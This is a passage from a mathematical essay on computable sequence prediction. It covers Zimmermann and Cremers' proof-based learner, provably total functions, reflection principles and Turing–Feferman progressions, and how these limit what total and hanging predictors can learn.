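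This is not quite enough, because the learner considers new programs at every step, and many tiny weights could add up. But the numbers 2^−length have a finite sum, so for any ε > 0 there is a length L such that the programs longer than L have a total weight below ε/2. Only finitely many programs have length L or less, and the weights of the remaining programs among them eventually add up to less than ε/2 too. The total weight of the remaining programs therefore eventually falls below ε, while the weight of the correct programs is at least c, so the correct programs' share tends to 1. If c = 1/64, for example, their share is above 99% once the remaining weight is below 1/6400.

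Zimmermann and Cremers divide the programs slightly differently, counting as correct only those that write s and whose running time is dominated by some provably total function. In their proof, they then state that the weight of all other programs tends to 0, which need not be true. The guard function grows faster than each provably total function, but the running time of a program outside their group may also stay below it, and the program may then keep its weight. Such a program does no harm because it predicts the right bits, and the proof works if we count it with p.

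Their proof shows only that the share of the correct programs tends to 1, but their definition of learning requires a probability close to 1 for the entire true continuation, however long. The penalty for switches makes this provable too. When a candidate gets the next bit wrong, either by writing the wrong bit or by running out of time, the learner discards or suspends it at the next step. If the candidate returns, it has at most half its previous weight. Over the whole infinite sequence, a program of length l can therefore put a total weight of at most 2^−l + 2^−(l+1) + 2^−(l+2) + …, or 2 × 2^−l, on wrong bits. For all programs together, the total is at most 2.

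Since this total is finite, the part of it that falls after step n shrinks to 0 as n grows. The learner turns weights into probabilities by dividing them by their sum, which is at least c from step N on. The probabilities it gives to wrong bits after step n therefore also add up to an amount that shrinks to 0. The probability of the whole true continuation is at least 1 minus this amount, so it approaches 1 as n grows, for continuations of every length at once.

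The theorem is consistent with Putnam's argument. Λ(T) is a total predictor, so the diagonal construction produces a computable sequence that Λ(T) does not learn. The theorem implies that every program for this sequence is extremely slow. Its running time infinitely often exceeds each function that T proves total.

### Why a bound is enough

The learner finds p by searching all bit strings, and it checks p by running it and comparing its output with the data. It needs T only for a time limit, so T does not have to prove anything about p. A proof that 2ⁿ is total gives the learner such a limit without mentioning p. For the theorem to apply, p's running time must eventually stay below some such limit, but nobody has to prove that it does.

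The program z from the first section shows the difference. It writes a 0 for each n after checking that no number below n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. The time this check takes is bounded by a function that T can prove total. Since T is consistent, z never finds such a proof and stays below the bound. The learner therefore keeps z as a candidate on the sequence of zeros, although T can't prove that z writes an infinite sequence.

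A single totality proof is also enough for infinitely many programs. Zimmermann and Cremers give the example of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than every primitive recursive function and which PA proves total. Once Λ(PA) derives this theorem, it has a time limit that is eventually long enough for every program whose running time the Ackermann function dominates. PA also proves that some much faster-growing functions are total.

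But using bounds doesn't extend the theorem's guarantee to any new sequences. Zimmermann and Cremers point out that if T proves that a suitable bound for p is total, then T also proves that some program writing the same sequence is total, provided T meets some weak conditions. The previous section's construction gives such a program, which runs p with a time limit of f(n) + k steps and fills in zeros if p exceeds it. T needs no facts about p to prove that this program keeps writing bits, because the program writes them whether or not p exceeds the limit.

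A learner that enumerated only the programs that T proves total would therefore succeed on all the sequences that the theorem covers. Unlike that learner, Λ(T) can use p itself, with a weight that depends mainly on p's length, and it doesn't need a proof about each program before trying it.

### Hutter's proof search

Zimmermann and Cremers took the idea of searching through proofs and programs together from an algorithm in Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), which deals with computing rather than learning. We have a program or other exact specification for a function and want its value at x as quickly as possible. A faster program may exist, but we don't know which one it is.

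Hutter's algorithm does three things in parallel. It spends a tenth of its time listing proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that some program computes the specified function within some time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list. It spends another tenth computing these bounds for the given input x to find the program with the smallest one. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the smallest bound found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Before each new run, it switches programs if it has found one with a smaller bound. When the program halts during a run, the algorithm prints the program's output and stops.

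Suppose a program p provably computes the function within a provable time bound t(x). Hutter shows that his algorithm then needs at most 5 × t(x) steps, plus a constant times the time it takes to compute t(x), plus another constant. His example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and some known methods take a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knew whether any method could do it in a constant times n² log n steps. If such a method exists, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that method on large matrices, even though nobody has found it.

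The constants are enormous. If the shortest suitable proof is 1,000 bits long, Hutter estimates that the added constant is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, because the algorithm may have to go through all the shorter proofs first. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), remarks that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense within this universe and that one may regard such methods as academic exercises. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and suggests that better theorem-provers could reduce them.

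Unlike Λ(T), Hutter's algorithm needs proofs that the programs it runs are correct, because it has no other way to check their answers. If a program multiplies two large matrices quickly, we can't tell from its output alone whether the result is correct. An older method by Leonid Levin runs all programs in parallel without proofs, but it works only for problems where one can check a proposed answer directly. Prediction is such a problem, since the next bit of data shows whether a program was right. Λ(T) can therefore check predictions against the data, and it uses T only to decide how long to run each program.

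### Noise, speed and running time

The theorem covers only deterministic sequences. A program that predicts every bit of a sequence except one is permanently eliminated when it gets that bit wrong. If the data contain finitely many random errors, the learner can still succeed, because a longer program can include the errors. But if the errors continue unpredictably forever, no program writes the sequence and the theorem does not apply. Solomonoff's method can handle such data by mixing probability distributions. Zimmermann and Cremers expect their result to extend to random sources but leave this to future research.

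The theorem also gives no rate of learning. Its proof bounds the number of mistakes only after step N, from which point p keeps its weight c. Each time the learner gives the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, the wrong predictions have at least half the total weight, and so at least c/2. Wrong predictions can use up a total weight of at most 2, so this happens at most 4/c times, or 256 times if c is 1/64. But N depends on where the proof of a suitable bound appears in the list of theorems, and c depends on how often the learner suspends p before then. We can't determine either number from the data. Zimmermann and Cremers (2021), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence and Effective Universal Induction*, note that this kind of learning implies nothing about accuracy on the early part of a sequence.

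Even a learner that has found the right program may be useless in practice. Λ(T) is computable, but in the simple example above the limit after 50 bits would be at least 2⁵⁰ steps, and there can be up to about 2⁵⁰ programs to run, so a single prediction could take as many as 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. A stronger theory makes this worse because it proves faster-growing functions total, so g is eventually larger, and the learner runs each stuck program for the whole limit each time it predicts. The theorem allows this because it assumes that the next bit arrives only after the learner has finished. Otherwise, as Zimmermann and Cremers point out, a correct prediction may arrive only after the event it predicts.

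Zimmermann writes on his University of Bonn page, *Dr. Jörg Zimmermann*, that his work has since moved from making universal induction computable to making it efficient. He wants to measure an algorithm by the resources it needs on inputs that actually occur, rather than by how those needs grow in the long run. His working hypothesis is that the two measures usually differ in artificial intelligence. If so, a method could improve enormously on realistic inputs without any change in its long-run behaviour. The generator-predictor theorem describes only the long-run behaviour.

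## Is provability the exact limit of learning?

The generator-predictor theorem guarantees that Λ(T) learns a sequence if T proves the totality of a function that bounds the time needed to write the sequence. A theory that proves faster-growing functions total therefore gives a stronger guarantee. The converse of the theorem is false for a single theory, because Λ(T) can also learn other sequences, but a similar converse is true of all sound theories taken together.

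### How the guarantee grows with the axioms

Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s, is the study of which axioms a theorem needs. Many classical theorems correspond to one of five standard theories, which Zimmermann and Cremers use to compare learners. The weakest, RCA₀, has axioms stating that computable sets exist, and it allows induction only for Σ1 statements. A stronger one, ACA₀, has axioms stating that every set defined by a formula of arithmetic exists. ACA₀ proves exactly the same statements about numbers alone as PA does.

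The functions that RCA₀ proves total are exactly the primitive recursive ones. Ferreira's *A simple proof of Parsons' theorem* credits Charles Parsons with this result for the part of PA that has the same restricted induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* also names Mints and Takeuti. A sequence is primitive recursive exactly when some program writes it within a primitive recursive time limit, so the guarantee for Λ(RCA₀) covers exactly the primitive recursive sequences.

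The Ackermann function grows too fast for RCA₀ to prove it total. It is defined in rows, starting with A(0, n) = n + 1. To get A(m + 1, n), start with 1 and apply row m to it n + 1 times. Row 1 is then n + 2, row 2 is 2n + 3, row 3 is 2^(n+3) − 3, and row 4 is a tower of n + 3 twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), minus 3. Every row is primitive recursive, but A(n, n) moves to a higher row as n increases, so it eventually exceeds every fixed row.

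RCA₀ can prove that any particular row is total. If row m is total, an induction on n shows that row m + 1 is total too, and RCA₀ allows this induction because the statement "A(m + 1, n) has a value" is Σ1. To prove that all the rows are total, we need an induction on m for the statement "for every n, A(m, n) has a value". This statement is Π2, so RCA₀ does not allow the induction, but PA and ACA₀ do.

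The Goodstein function grows too fast for even PA to prove that it is total. To compute it, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. The function's value is the number of steps needed to reach 0. Starting from 3 = 2 + 1, the steps give 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the value at 3 is 5.

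| n | A(n, n) | Goodstein steps from n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 61 | 5 |
| 4 | a tower of seven 2s, minus 3 | 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 |

The last Goodstein value has more than 121 million digits. The Ackermann function is still much larger at 4, but the Goodstein function eventually overtakes it.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the process always reaches 0. His proof replaces the changing base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. The resulting ordinals get smaller at every step, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. These ordinals all lie below the ordinal ε₀, and PA can't prove that every suitably described decreasing sequence below ε₀ ends. ε₀ also limits which functions PA can prove total. According to *Provable Functions of PA*, if a bounded search can check a function's values, PA proves the function total exactly when some function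 defined by recursion below ε₀ bounds it.

If some program writes a sequence in about A(n, n) steps but no program writes it in primitive recursive time, the theorem guarantees that Λ(ACA₀) learns the sequence but doesn't guarantee that Λ(RCA₀) does. Of the other three theories, WKL₀ proves no more functions total than RCA₀ does, while ATR₀ and Π¹₁-CA₀ are stronger than ACA₀ and prove the Goodstein function total.

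### Learning beyond the guarantee

Zimmermann and Cremers go further and state that Λ(RCA₀) cannot learn the sequence of Ackermann speed. They also write that a sequence without a provable time bound is indistinguishable, even in the limit, from one that no program writes. Their theorem doesn't support either statement, because it gives only a sufficient condition for learning.

The learner's only time limit is the guard function g, which dominates every function that T proves total. T therefore can't prove g total, since it would then also prove g + 1 total, and g does not dominate g + 1. But the proof of the generator-predictor theorem works for any program whose running time g dominates, whether or not T can prove a bound on that running time, so Λ(T) learns every sequence that such a program writes.

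How far g grows beyond the provable bounds depends on the order in which a program lists T's theorems. Zimmermann and Cremers put no condition on this order. The following three results are not in their paper but follow from its definitions.

Λ(T) can learn any single computable sequence if T's theorems are listed in an order chosen for that sequence. Let h(n) be the time that some program for the sequence needs to write the first n bits. For each n, T proves that the constant function with value h(n) is total, because a program for it only prints a fixed number. We can list these theorems early enough that g(n) is at least h(n) for every n, and put the rest of T's theorems between them. Λ(T) then always has enough time to run the program. With such an order, even Λ(RCA₀) can learn a sequence of Goodstein speed.

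Λ(RCA₀) also learns sequences of Ackermann speed without a使 program that computes h to list the theorems. We can list them in the ordinary way, by checking all strings of symbols from the shortest up. This works because RCA₀ has surprisingly short proofs about very high rows of the Ackermann function. Call a number good if its row is total. RCA₀ proves that 0 is good, and that m + 1 is good whenever m is. Call a number additive if adding it to any good number gives a good number, and multiplicative if multiplying any additive number by it gives an additive number. Simple arithmetic shows that 2 is multiplicative, that the product of two multiplicative numbers is multiplicative, and that every multiplicative number is good.

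RCA₀ can therefore start with 2 and square repeatedly instead of moving up one row at a time. Five squarings reach row 4,294,967,296. In general, j squarings reach row 2^(2^j), and the length of the proof is at most polynomial in j. The number of strings up to a given length is exponential in that length, so the theorem that this row is total appears at position 2^(p(j)) or earlier, for some polynomial p. For large j, this is far smaller than 2^(2^j). For all large n, the first n theorems therefore include one proving that a row well above row n is total, which makes g(n) larger than A(n, n).

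Λ(RCA₀) also fails for some orders, as Zimmermann and Cremers claim. Suppose T contains at least RCA₀, and s is a computable sequence for which T proves no suitable time bound. We begin the list with harmless theorems such as 0 = 0, 1 = 1 and 2 = 2, and run the learner on s while we extend the list. Each time the learner gives the true next bit a probability of at most 1/2, we add one theorem from an ordinary list and then return to harmless ones.

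The wait for the next mistake always ends. If it went on forever, the list would contain only finitely many totality theorems, and T could prove that the learner using this list is total. We could then compute s with a program that stores the bits up to the last mistake and outputs the learner's guesses after that. T would also prove this program total, so its running time would be a provable bound for s, which contradicts our assumption that s has none. Therefore every theorem of T eventually appears in the list, and the learner still makes infinitely many mistakes on s.

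Together with the generator-predictor theorem, this implies that Λ(T) learns s under every order of the theorems if and only if T proves a suitable time bound for s. If we fix one order, the learner may also learn sequences for which T proves no bound.

### An exact limit for all sound theories

If we let both the theory and the learner vary, we get an equivalence that does not depend on any order. Some total next-bit predictor can learn a set of sequences if and only if some sound theory proves, for each sequence in the set, the totality of some program that writes it. This follows from Barzdin's result that the learnable sets are those contained in uniformly computable families.

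Suppose first that there is such a theory T. A program can list all the bit-writing programs that T proves total. Since T is sound, these programs are total. They therefore form a uniformly computable family, which can be learned by enumeration.

For the other direction, suppose that a total predictor learns the set. By Barzdin's result, there is a total program e that, given k and x, computes bit x of the k-th sequence in some family that contains the set. We add the axiom "e is total" to PA. The axiom is true, so the new theory is sound. For each fixed k, the new theory proves that the program that takes input x and runs e on k and x is total. Each sequence in the set is computed by one of these programs.

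A single theory must cover the whole set. Any one computable sequence has a total program p, and the sound theory PA plus "p is total" covers it. But no sound theory covers all computable sequences, since a total predictor could then learn them all, which Putnam's argument rules out. The equivalence also doesn't give us an independent way to find out what is learnable, because we must already know that e is total to know that the new axiom is true.

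The same limit applies to some learners that look quite different. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, explains that every total predictor makes the same guesses as some learner by enumeration. He also considers Bayesian learners, which start from a probability distribution over sequences, called a prior, and update it on the data. If learning requires the probability of the true next bit to tend to 1, a Bayesian learner with a computable prior can learn a set if and only if a total predictor can.

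Belot turns such a Bayesian learner into a total predictor by using a diagonal argument to find a computable threshold between 1/2 and 1 that none of the prior's probabilities equals. Comparing a probability with this threshold always takes a finite time. If the predictor instead guessed 0 whenever the probability of a 0 was above 1/2, it might not be total, because approximations may never settle whether the probability is above 1/2. Belot's predictor is eventually right whenever the probability of the true bit tends to 1.

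### Learners that may hang

The equivalence fails if the learner doesn't have to answer on all data. The standard example is the class of self-describing functions from the first section, where f(0) is the code of a program for f. A learner can identify these functions in the limit, but no uniformly computable family contains them all.

Zeugmann and Zilles prove this by showing that every total computable function appears, shifted by one place, in some self-describing function. For any total computable function h, a fixed-point theorem gives a program with code i that outputs i on input 0 and h(x) on input x + 1. The function it computes is self-describing. If a uniformly computable family of total functions contained all the self-describing functions, deleting the first value of each function would give another such family that contained every total computable function. The diagonal argument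 rules this out. Balbach has checked the same proof by computer.

So no sound theory proves, for every self-describing function, that some program computing it is total. The learner succeeds without such proofs because its data are guaranteed to come from this set.

For sequences of bits, Belot uses a version in which a self-describing sequence begins with k zeros followed by a 1, and program k writes the whole sequence. A predictor guesses 0 until it sees the first 1, and then runs program k. It makes only one mistake on any self-describing sequence. On other sequences, program k may loop, and the predictor then makes no further predictions.

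To measure how much this predictor gains, Belot uses a game that Fortnow and colleagues also used to compare learnable sets. Two players take turns adding one or more bits to a sequence. Player 1 wins if the infinite result belongs to a given set, and Player 2 wins otherwise. The set counts as small if Player 2 has a computable winning strategy. Any set that a total predictor learns is small, since Player 2 can always add bits that the predictor gets wrong. Player 2 can even add enough of them in each turn to push the predictor's success rate below 1/3. So no total predictor can do better than chance in the long run on every sequence in a set that isn't small.

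The set of self-describing sequences is not small. Suppose Player 2 uses some computable strategy and Player 1 adds k zeros and a 1 on every turn. The result is a computable sequence that depends on k. By the same kind of fixed-point theorem, for some k, program k writes exactly this sequence. The sequence is therefore self-describing, and Player 1 wins.

Self-describing sequences work only with a particular numbering of programs, so their learnability may seem to depend on a coding trick. Belot replies that hanging predictors have some advantages that do not depend on such tricks. Karlis Podnieks showed in 1975 that a single predictor that is allowed to hang has an error rate tending to 0 on every computable sequence. After n bits, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel. It waits until one of them has reproduced all n bits and written another, which becomes its guess.

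If program 10 writes the sequence, the predictor may give no answer at any of the first 1,024 steps, but after that it always answers. Each wrong guess eliminates a program, so there are at most about 20 wrong guesses in the first million bits. Counting both missing and wrong answers, the predictor fails at most about 1,044 times in a million, or 0.1%. Each step must be treated as a separate run, because a predictor that had to finish one answer before reading the next bit could hang at the start and never reach the steps where it succeeds.

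A predictor that is allowed to hang still cannot learn every computable sequence, if learning means being right from some point on. To show this, we add one step to Putnam's construction. Before adding each bit that contradicts a guess, we search for a continuation of the string on which the predictor answers. If the predictor learned every computable sequence, this search would always succeed, and we would build a computable sequence on which the predictor makes infinitely many mistakes.

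Bayesian learners can match hanging predictors too, but then they can't make confident predictions. Belot constructs a prior that starts with a probability of 1/2 for each value of the next bit. If the predictor answers after k steps of computation, the probability of the bit it guessed rises by 1/10^(k+1). That bit is then always the more likely one, but even a correct guess after ten steps gets a probability only a hundred-billionth above 1/2. If the predictor hangs, the probability remains exactly 1/2, and no finite calculation can confirm that.

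Belot proves that something like this is unavoidable. Suppose a prior's guesses are eventually right on every sequence in a set, and that on each sequence its probabilities eventually stay at least some fixed distance from 1/2. Then a total predictor can also learn the set. To learn more than total predictors can, a Bayesian's probabilities must therefore keep returning arbitrarily close to 1/2 on some sequences, however much data there is. A computable prior that learns all the self-describing sequences in this weak sense also can't give probability 1 to the set of computable sequences, so a Bayesian who knows that the data are computable has to ignore this knowledge to learn all of these sequences.

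### Hypotheses that may not be total

A learner that outputs a hypothesis on all data can also learn more than uniformly computable families, if it may propose programs that are not total. The running times of total programs are an example that needs no self-reference. For each total program i, let f(x) be the number of steps that i takes on input x. To test whether a program fits the data, we run it on each x in the data for f(x) steps and check that it halts on exactly the last step. The test always ends, even if the program loops on other inputs. Zeugmann and Zilles use this property to show that learning by enumeration identifies all these running-time functions.

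No uniformly computable family contains them all. A single computable function b dominates every member of such a family, and it is easy to write a total program that always takes more than b(x) steps. The learner has a wider reach, but its hypotheses are weaker, because a program that fits all the data so far may loop on the next input, and the test does not rule this out.

The method has no advantage over a total predictor for functions whose only values are 0 and 1. Zeugmann and Zilles show that if a learner's hypotheses fit whatever data it receives, there is a computable function h(x, y) that eventually bounds the time a correct program needs to output y on input x. If y can only be 0 or 1, h(x, 0) + h(x, 1) bounds the time for either value. This gives one computable time limit for all the functions the learner learns, so a total predictor can learn them too.

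Relaxing the demands on the hypotheses further allows a learner to succeed on still more sets of functions. Balbach's computer-checked proofs show that learners whose hypotheses only have to fit the data succeed on more sets than learners whose hypotheses must be total. Learners that only have to settle on a correct program succeed on more still, and learners that may switch between correct programs forever succeed on the most. None of these learners can learn all total computable functions. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) starts from this failure to learn from inputs and outputs alone.

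Total predictors are also easier to combine. If a program lists infinitely many of them, a single total predictor can learn everything that any of them learns. Learners without totality guarantees can't always be combined this way. One learner can identify all the self-describing functions, and another can identify all the functions that are 0 from some point on, but Barzdin proved that no single learner can identify every function in the union of the two sets.

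His proof builds a function against a given learner. The function starts with a number i and continues with zeros, while we run each of the learner's hypotheses to see what it gives for the next value. As soon as a hypothesis gives a value, we put a different value in that place and continue. If the search stops finding values, the function is 0 from some point on, and all later hypotheses are wrong because they give no next value. Otherwise, infinitely many hypotheses are wrong, and the fixed-point theorem lets us choose i to be the code of the function. In either case, the function belongs to one of the two sets and the learner fails on it, even if allowed to switch between correct programs forever.

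## Can a theory verify the learner built on it?

The learner Λ(T) runs the functions that T proves total, so it depends on those proofs being right. If T is 1-consistent, the functions are total and the learner always outputs a prediction. T can't prove that the learner always outputs a prediction unless T's 1-consistency is added as an assumption.

### Why T cannot prove that its learner always answers

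T can't prove the guard function g total, as we saw in the previous section. If T could, it would also prove g + 1 total, say as its 500th theorem. The learner would then use g + 1 to compute g(500), so g(500) would have to be at least g(500) + 1, which is impossible.

Λ(T) computes g(n) at every step n, and T proves that the learner can't finish step n unless this computation ends. If T proved that Λ(T) always answers, it would also prove that g is total. T doesn't prove that g is total, so it doesn't prove that Λ(T) always answers.

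T also cannot prove that any other program making the same predictions as Λ(T) is total. The program z from the first section, by contrast, does have an equivalent that T proves total. Suppose T proved some program P total, and P made the same predictions as Λ(T). Putnam's construction turns P into a program that writes a sequence P does not learn. T would prove this second program total too, and so would prove a time bound for the sequence. By the generator-predictor theorem, Λ(T) would then learn the sequence. This is a contradiction, because Λ(T) makes the same predictions as P and so does not learn it.

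The argument applies to any total predictor, not just Λ(T). If the predictor learns every sequence for which T proves a time bound, T can't prove that the predictor is total. Proving that requires a theory that proves more functions total than T does. For example, PA proves that Λ(RCA₀) is total.

### The missing assumption is 1-consistency

T comes close to proving that g is total. For each particular n, it proves that g(n) has a value, because the finished computation can be turned into a proof. It also proves the general statement "for every n, T proves that g(n) has a value". If one of the first n theorems states that f is total, T can derive that f halts on n, and can do so for all such functions at once. T lacks only the step from "T proves that g(n) has a value" to "g(n) has a value".

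This step is an instance of a reflection principle, an axiom stating that what T proves, within some class of statements, is true. Here the class is the Σ1 statements, those of the form "this computation halts", so the principle states that T is 1-consistent. The totality of g is in fact equivalent to the 1-consistency of T, and the proof needs very little arithmetic:

- Suppose T is 1-consistent. For each n, T proves that all the computations needed for g(n) halt. This is a halting statement, so it is true, and g(n) has a value.
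- Suppose g is total, and T proves that some computation c halts. Then T also proves total the program that ignores its input and runs c. If this is the m-th theorem, the learner must run c to compute g(m). Since g(m) has a value, c halts.

The second part also describes what happens if T is not 1-consistent. The learner eventually starts a computation that never ends, and it makes no further predictions on any data. Nobody watching it could distinguish this computation from a very long one that eventually finishes.

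*On Shavrukov's non-isomorphism theorem for diagonalizable algebras* (Kolmakov, 2021) studies a function closely related to g, called the reflection function. For each proof in T up to a given size that ends in a statement "there is a y such that a checkable fact holds", this function finds the least such y, and it returns the largest of these numbers. Kolmakov shows that the reflection function dominates every non-decreasing function that T proves total, and that T does not prove the reflection function itself total. He works over elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA in which 2ⁿ is total but induction covers only formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. Even this theory proves that, for every n, T proves that the reflection function has a value at n.

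For PA, we can replace g with a function whose definition does not mention proofs. Let F₀(n) = n + 1. We get the next function's value at n by applying the current function n + 1 times, starting from n. At a limit ordinal such as ω, we choose an increasing sequence of smaller ordinals with that limit, and use the function for the n-th ordinal in the sequence to compute the value at n. F at ω grows roughly like the Ackermann function. Let ωₙ be a tower of n ω's, so that ω₂ is ω^ω. The limit of these towers is ε₀, and F at ε₀ outgrows every function that PA proves total.

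*A Uniform Characterization of Σ1-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2015) matches these functions to parts of PA. IΣₙ is PA with induction restricted to formulas with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is". For every n from 2 on, F at ωₙ is total if and only if everything that IΣₙ proves about halting is true. Logicians already knew this for each n separately, but the paper proves it for all n at once, inside IΣ₁. Each proof in PA uses finitely many induction axioms, so it is also a proof in some IΣₙ. PA is therefore 1-consistent if and only if all these functions are total, which is equivalent to F at ε₀ being total.

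The Goodstein function grows at a comparable rate, and its totality is also equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, so someone who accepts Goodstein's theorem has enough to verify Λ(PA). In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published another statement equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, a slight strengthening of Ramsey's theorem about colourings of finite sets.

A learner can cover everything that PA covers while relying on an assumption weaker than the 1-consistency of PA. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes a function F* that climbs the same hierarchy extremely slowly. F* still dominates every function that PA proves total, but F at ε₀ dominates every function that PA proves total with "F* is total" as an extra axiom, so PA does not prove its own 1-consistency even with this axiom. If we use F*(n) as the time limit instead of g(n), the proof of the generator-predictor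 theorem still works, and we need only the totality of F* to know that the learner always answers. This does not contradict the equivalence for g, whose proof assumed that every theorem of T eventually appears in the list. A learner may list the theorems of PA so slowly that a weak theory can't prove the list complete.

### Adding the missing axiom

If we apply Putnam's construction to Λ(T), we get a computable sequence s(T) that Λ(T) does not learn. T can't prove that the program for s(T) writes bits for ever, but a slightly stronger theory can.

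Let T′ be T with the added axiom "T is 1-consistent". T′ proves that g is total. Every other part of a step of Λ(T) has a definite time limit, so T′ also proves that Λ(T) always answers and that the program for s(T) writes bits forever. If T is sound, then T′ is also sound, so Λ(T′) learns s(T).

Λ(T′) also learns every other sequence that Λ(T) learns, including those that Λ(T) learns only because of a lucky order of theorems. For each such sequence, there is a program that stores the bits up to Λ(T)'s last mistake and then outputs Λ(T)'s guesses, and T′ proves that this program is total. With the new axiom, the learner therefore gains at least s(T) and loses nothing. But Λ(T′) fails on its own sequence, s(T′), for the same reason.

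The construction needs more than the 1-consistency of T. Let U be PA with the added axiom "PA is not 1-consistent". This axiom is false, but U is 1-consistent by a version of Gödel's second theorem for proofs that may use any true Π1 statement as an axiom. Kolmakov notes that such proofs obey the same basic laws as ordinary ones. So Λ(U) always answers. To verify this learner, we could add the true axiom "U is 1-consistent" to U. But the new theory then proves that PA, which is part of U, is also 1-consistent. This contradicts the axiom "PA is not 1-consistent", so the new theory is inconsistent and the learner built on it gets stuck.

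### Repeating the step

We can start from a sound theory T₀, add the 1-consistency of T₀ to get T₁, add the 1-consistency of T₁ to get T₂, and so on. Each new learner learns the sequence that the previous learner failed to learn. We can also combine all these theories into one, T_ω. Its learner learns every s(Tₙ) but not s(T_ω), so we add the 1-consistency of T_ω to get T_{ω+1} and continue. Alan Turing introduced such progressions in 1939, using consistency statements and some stronger reflection principles, and Solomon Feferman extended his work in 1962.

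To get from T_ω to T_{ω+1}, we have to write "T_ω is 1-consistent" as a statement of arithmetic, which requires describing T_ω by a program that lists its axioms. Many programs list the same axioms, and T may be unable to prove that they do. T_{ω+1} therefore depends on the program we choose as well as on the ordinal ω + 1. Turing and Feferman used Kleene's system of notations for ordinals, in which a notation for an infinite ordinal contains such programs.

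The choice can settle any true Π1 statement. Let φ be such a statement, for example Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true. Consider a progression that adds ordinary consistency statements. We write a program e that lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and checks one more number for a counterexample to φ after each theory. If it finds one, it adds the axiom "the theory that e lists is consistent". If φ is true, e never finds a counterexample, so it lists exactly T_ω.

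Adding the axiom "the theory that e lists is consistent" gives a new theory that proves φ. If φ were false, the theory that e lists would contain its own consistency statement, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent, which contradicts the new axiom.

This doesn't give us a usable way to prove Goldbach's conjecture in ω + 1 steps, even if the conjecture is true, because we know that e lists T_ω only if we already know that φ is true. If φ is false, the new theory is inconsistent. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, quotes Turing's own verdict: "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value."

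Learning depends on totality statements, which are Π2 and so need more than this trick. Turing conjectured that a progression could reach every true statement of arithmetic if each step added, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ". Feferman refuted this, but showed that the conjecture becomes true if each step adds the stronger axioms "for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)", one for each formula φ. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) determined how many steps this takes if the steps can follow any computable ordering that PA proves to be linear. For every true Π2 statement, some ordering of type ω + 1 is enough. No ordering of type ω or less is enough for all of them.

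For every computable sequence, there is therefore a progression from PA whose theory, after ω + 1 steps, gives a learner that succeeds on that sequence. No program can choose these progressions for us. Suppose a program listed only well-orderings, so that the theories built along them are sound, and every total program were provably total in one of these theories. We could then combine all the theories into a single sound theory that proves every total program total, which the diagonal argument from the first section rules out.

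Following a single path through Kleene's notations doesn't help either. Feferman showed that some paths lead to every truth of arithmetic, but as Walsh explains, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic. A program that proposes notations without checking them may include a bad one, which may cause the learner to hang.

*Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) recounts Turing's suggestion to restrict progressions to a few carefully chosen notations. Progressions can then be used to measure the strength of theories. With a standard notation and a weak starting theory, adding consistency statements reaches the Π1 theorems of PA after ε₀ steps, and those of PA plus the statement that PA is consistent after ε₀ × 2 steps. *On the inevitability of the consistency operator* (2017) notes that repeated 1-consistency statements often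 capture the Π2 theorems of natural theories in the same way. Since the guarantee of Λ(T) depends only on which functions T proves total, the number of steps also ranks the learners. But nobody has a general definition of a natural notation, and any single computable choice leaves some total programs without a proof that they are total.

### Machines that know their own code

T can describe Λ(T)'s program exactly but can't prove that Λ(T) always answers. Work on "knowing machines" finds the same conflict between a machine knowing its own program and knowing that its conclusions are true.

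In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) adds a symbol K, read as "I know that", to the language of PA. Four kinds of axioms fix its meaning. The knower knows every logically valid statement. If it knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ. If it knows φ, then φ is true (factivity). And if it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. In the full system, called epistemic arithmetic, it also knows all these axioms and those of PA. "Know" therefore describes an idealised agent that has drawn every logical consequence of what it knows. The word has no connection here with awareness or evidence. The agent is a machine if a program e can list everything it knows.

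William Reinhardt showed that a machine that knows its knowledge is true can't also know which program it is. Suppose it does. It can then construct a Gödel sentence G and know that G is true if and only if it does not know G. It can reason: "If I knew G, then G would be true, and so I would not know G. Therefore I do not know G." This conclusion is equivalent to G, so the machine now knows G. But then G is true, so the machine does not know G, which is a contradiction.

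Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could still know that it is some machine, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. The machine can know "there is a program that lists what I know" and also know that its knowledge is true, without contradiction. A contradiction would arise if, for a specific program e, the machine also knew "e lists what I know".

Suppose we build a proof-driven learner on the knowledge of Carlson's machine. The machine knows that some program lists all the functions it knows to be total, and that these functions are total, so it can conclude that a suitable guard function exists. But it can't know of any particular program that the program computes such a function. If it did, it would know that the function and the function plus 1 are both total. The function would then have to dominate itself plus 1, which is impossible.

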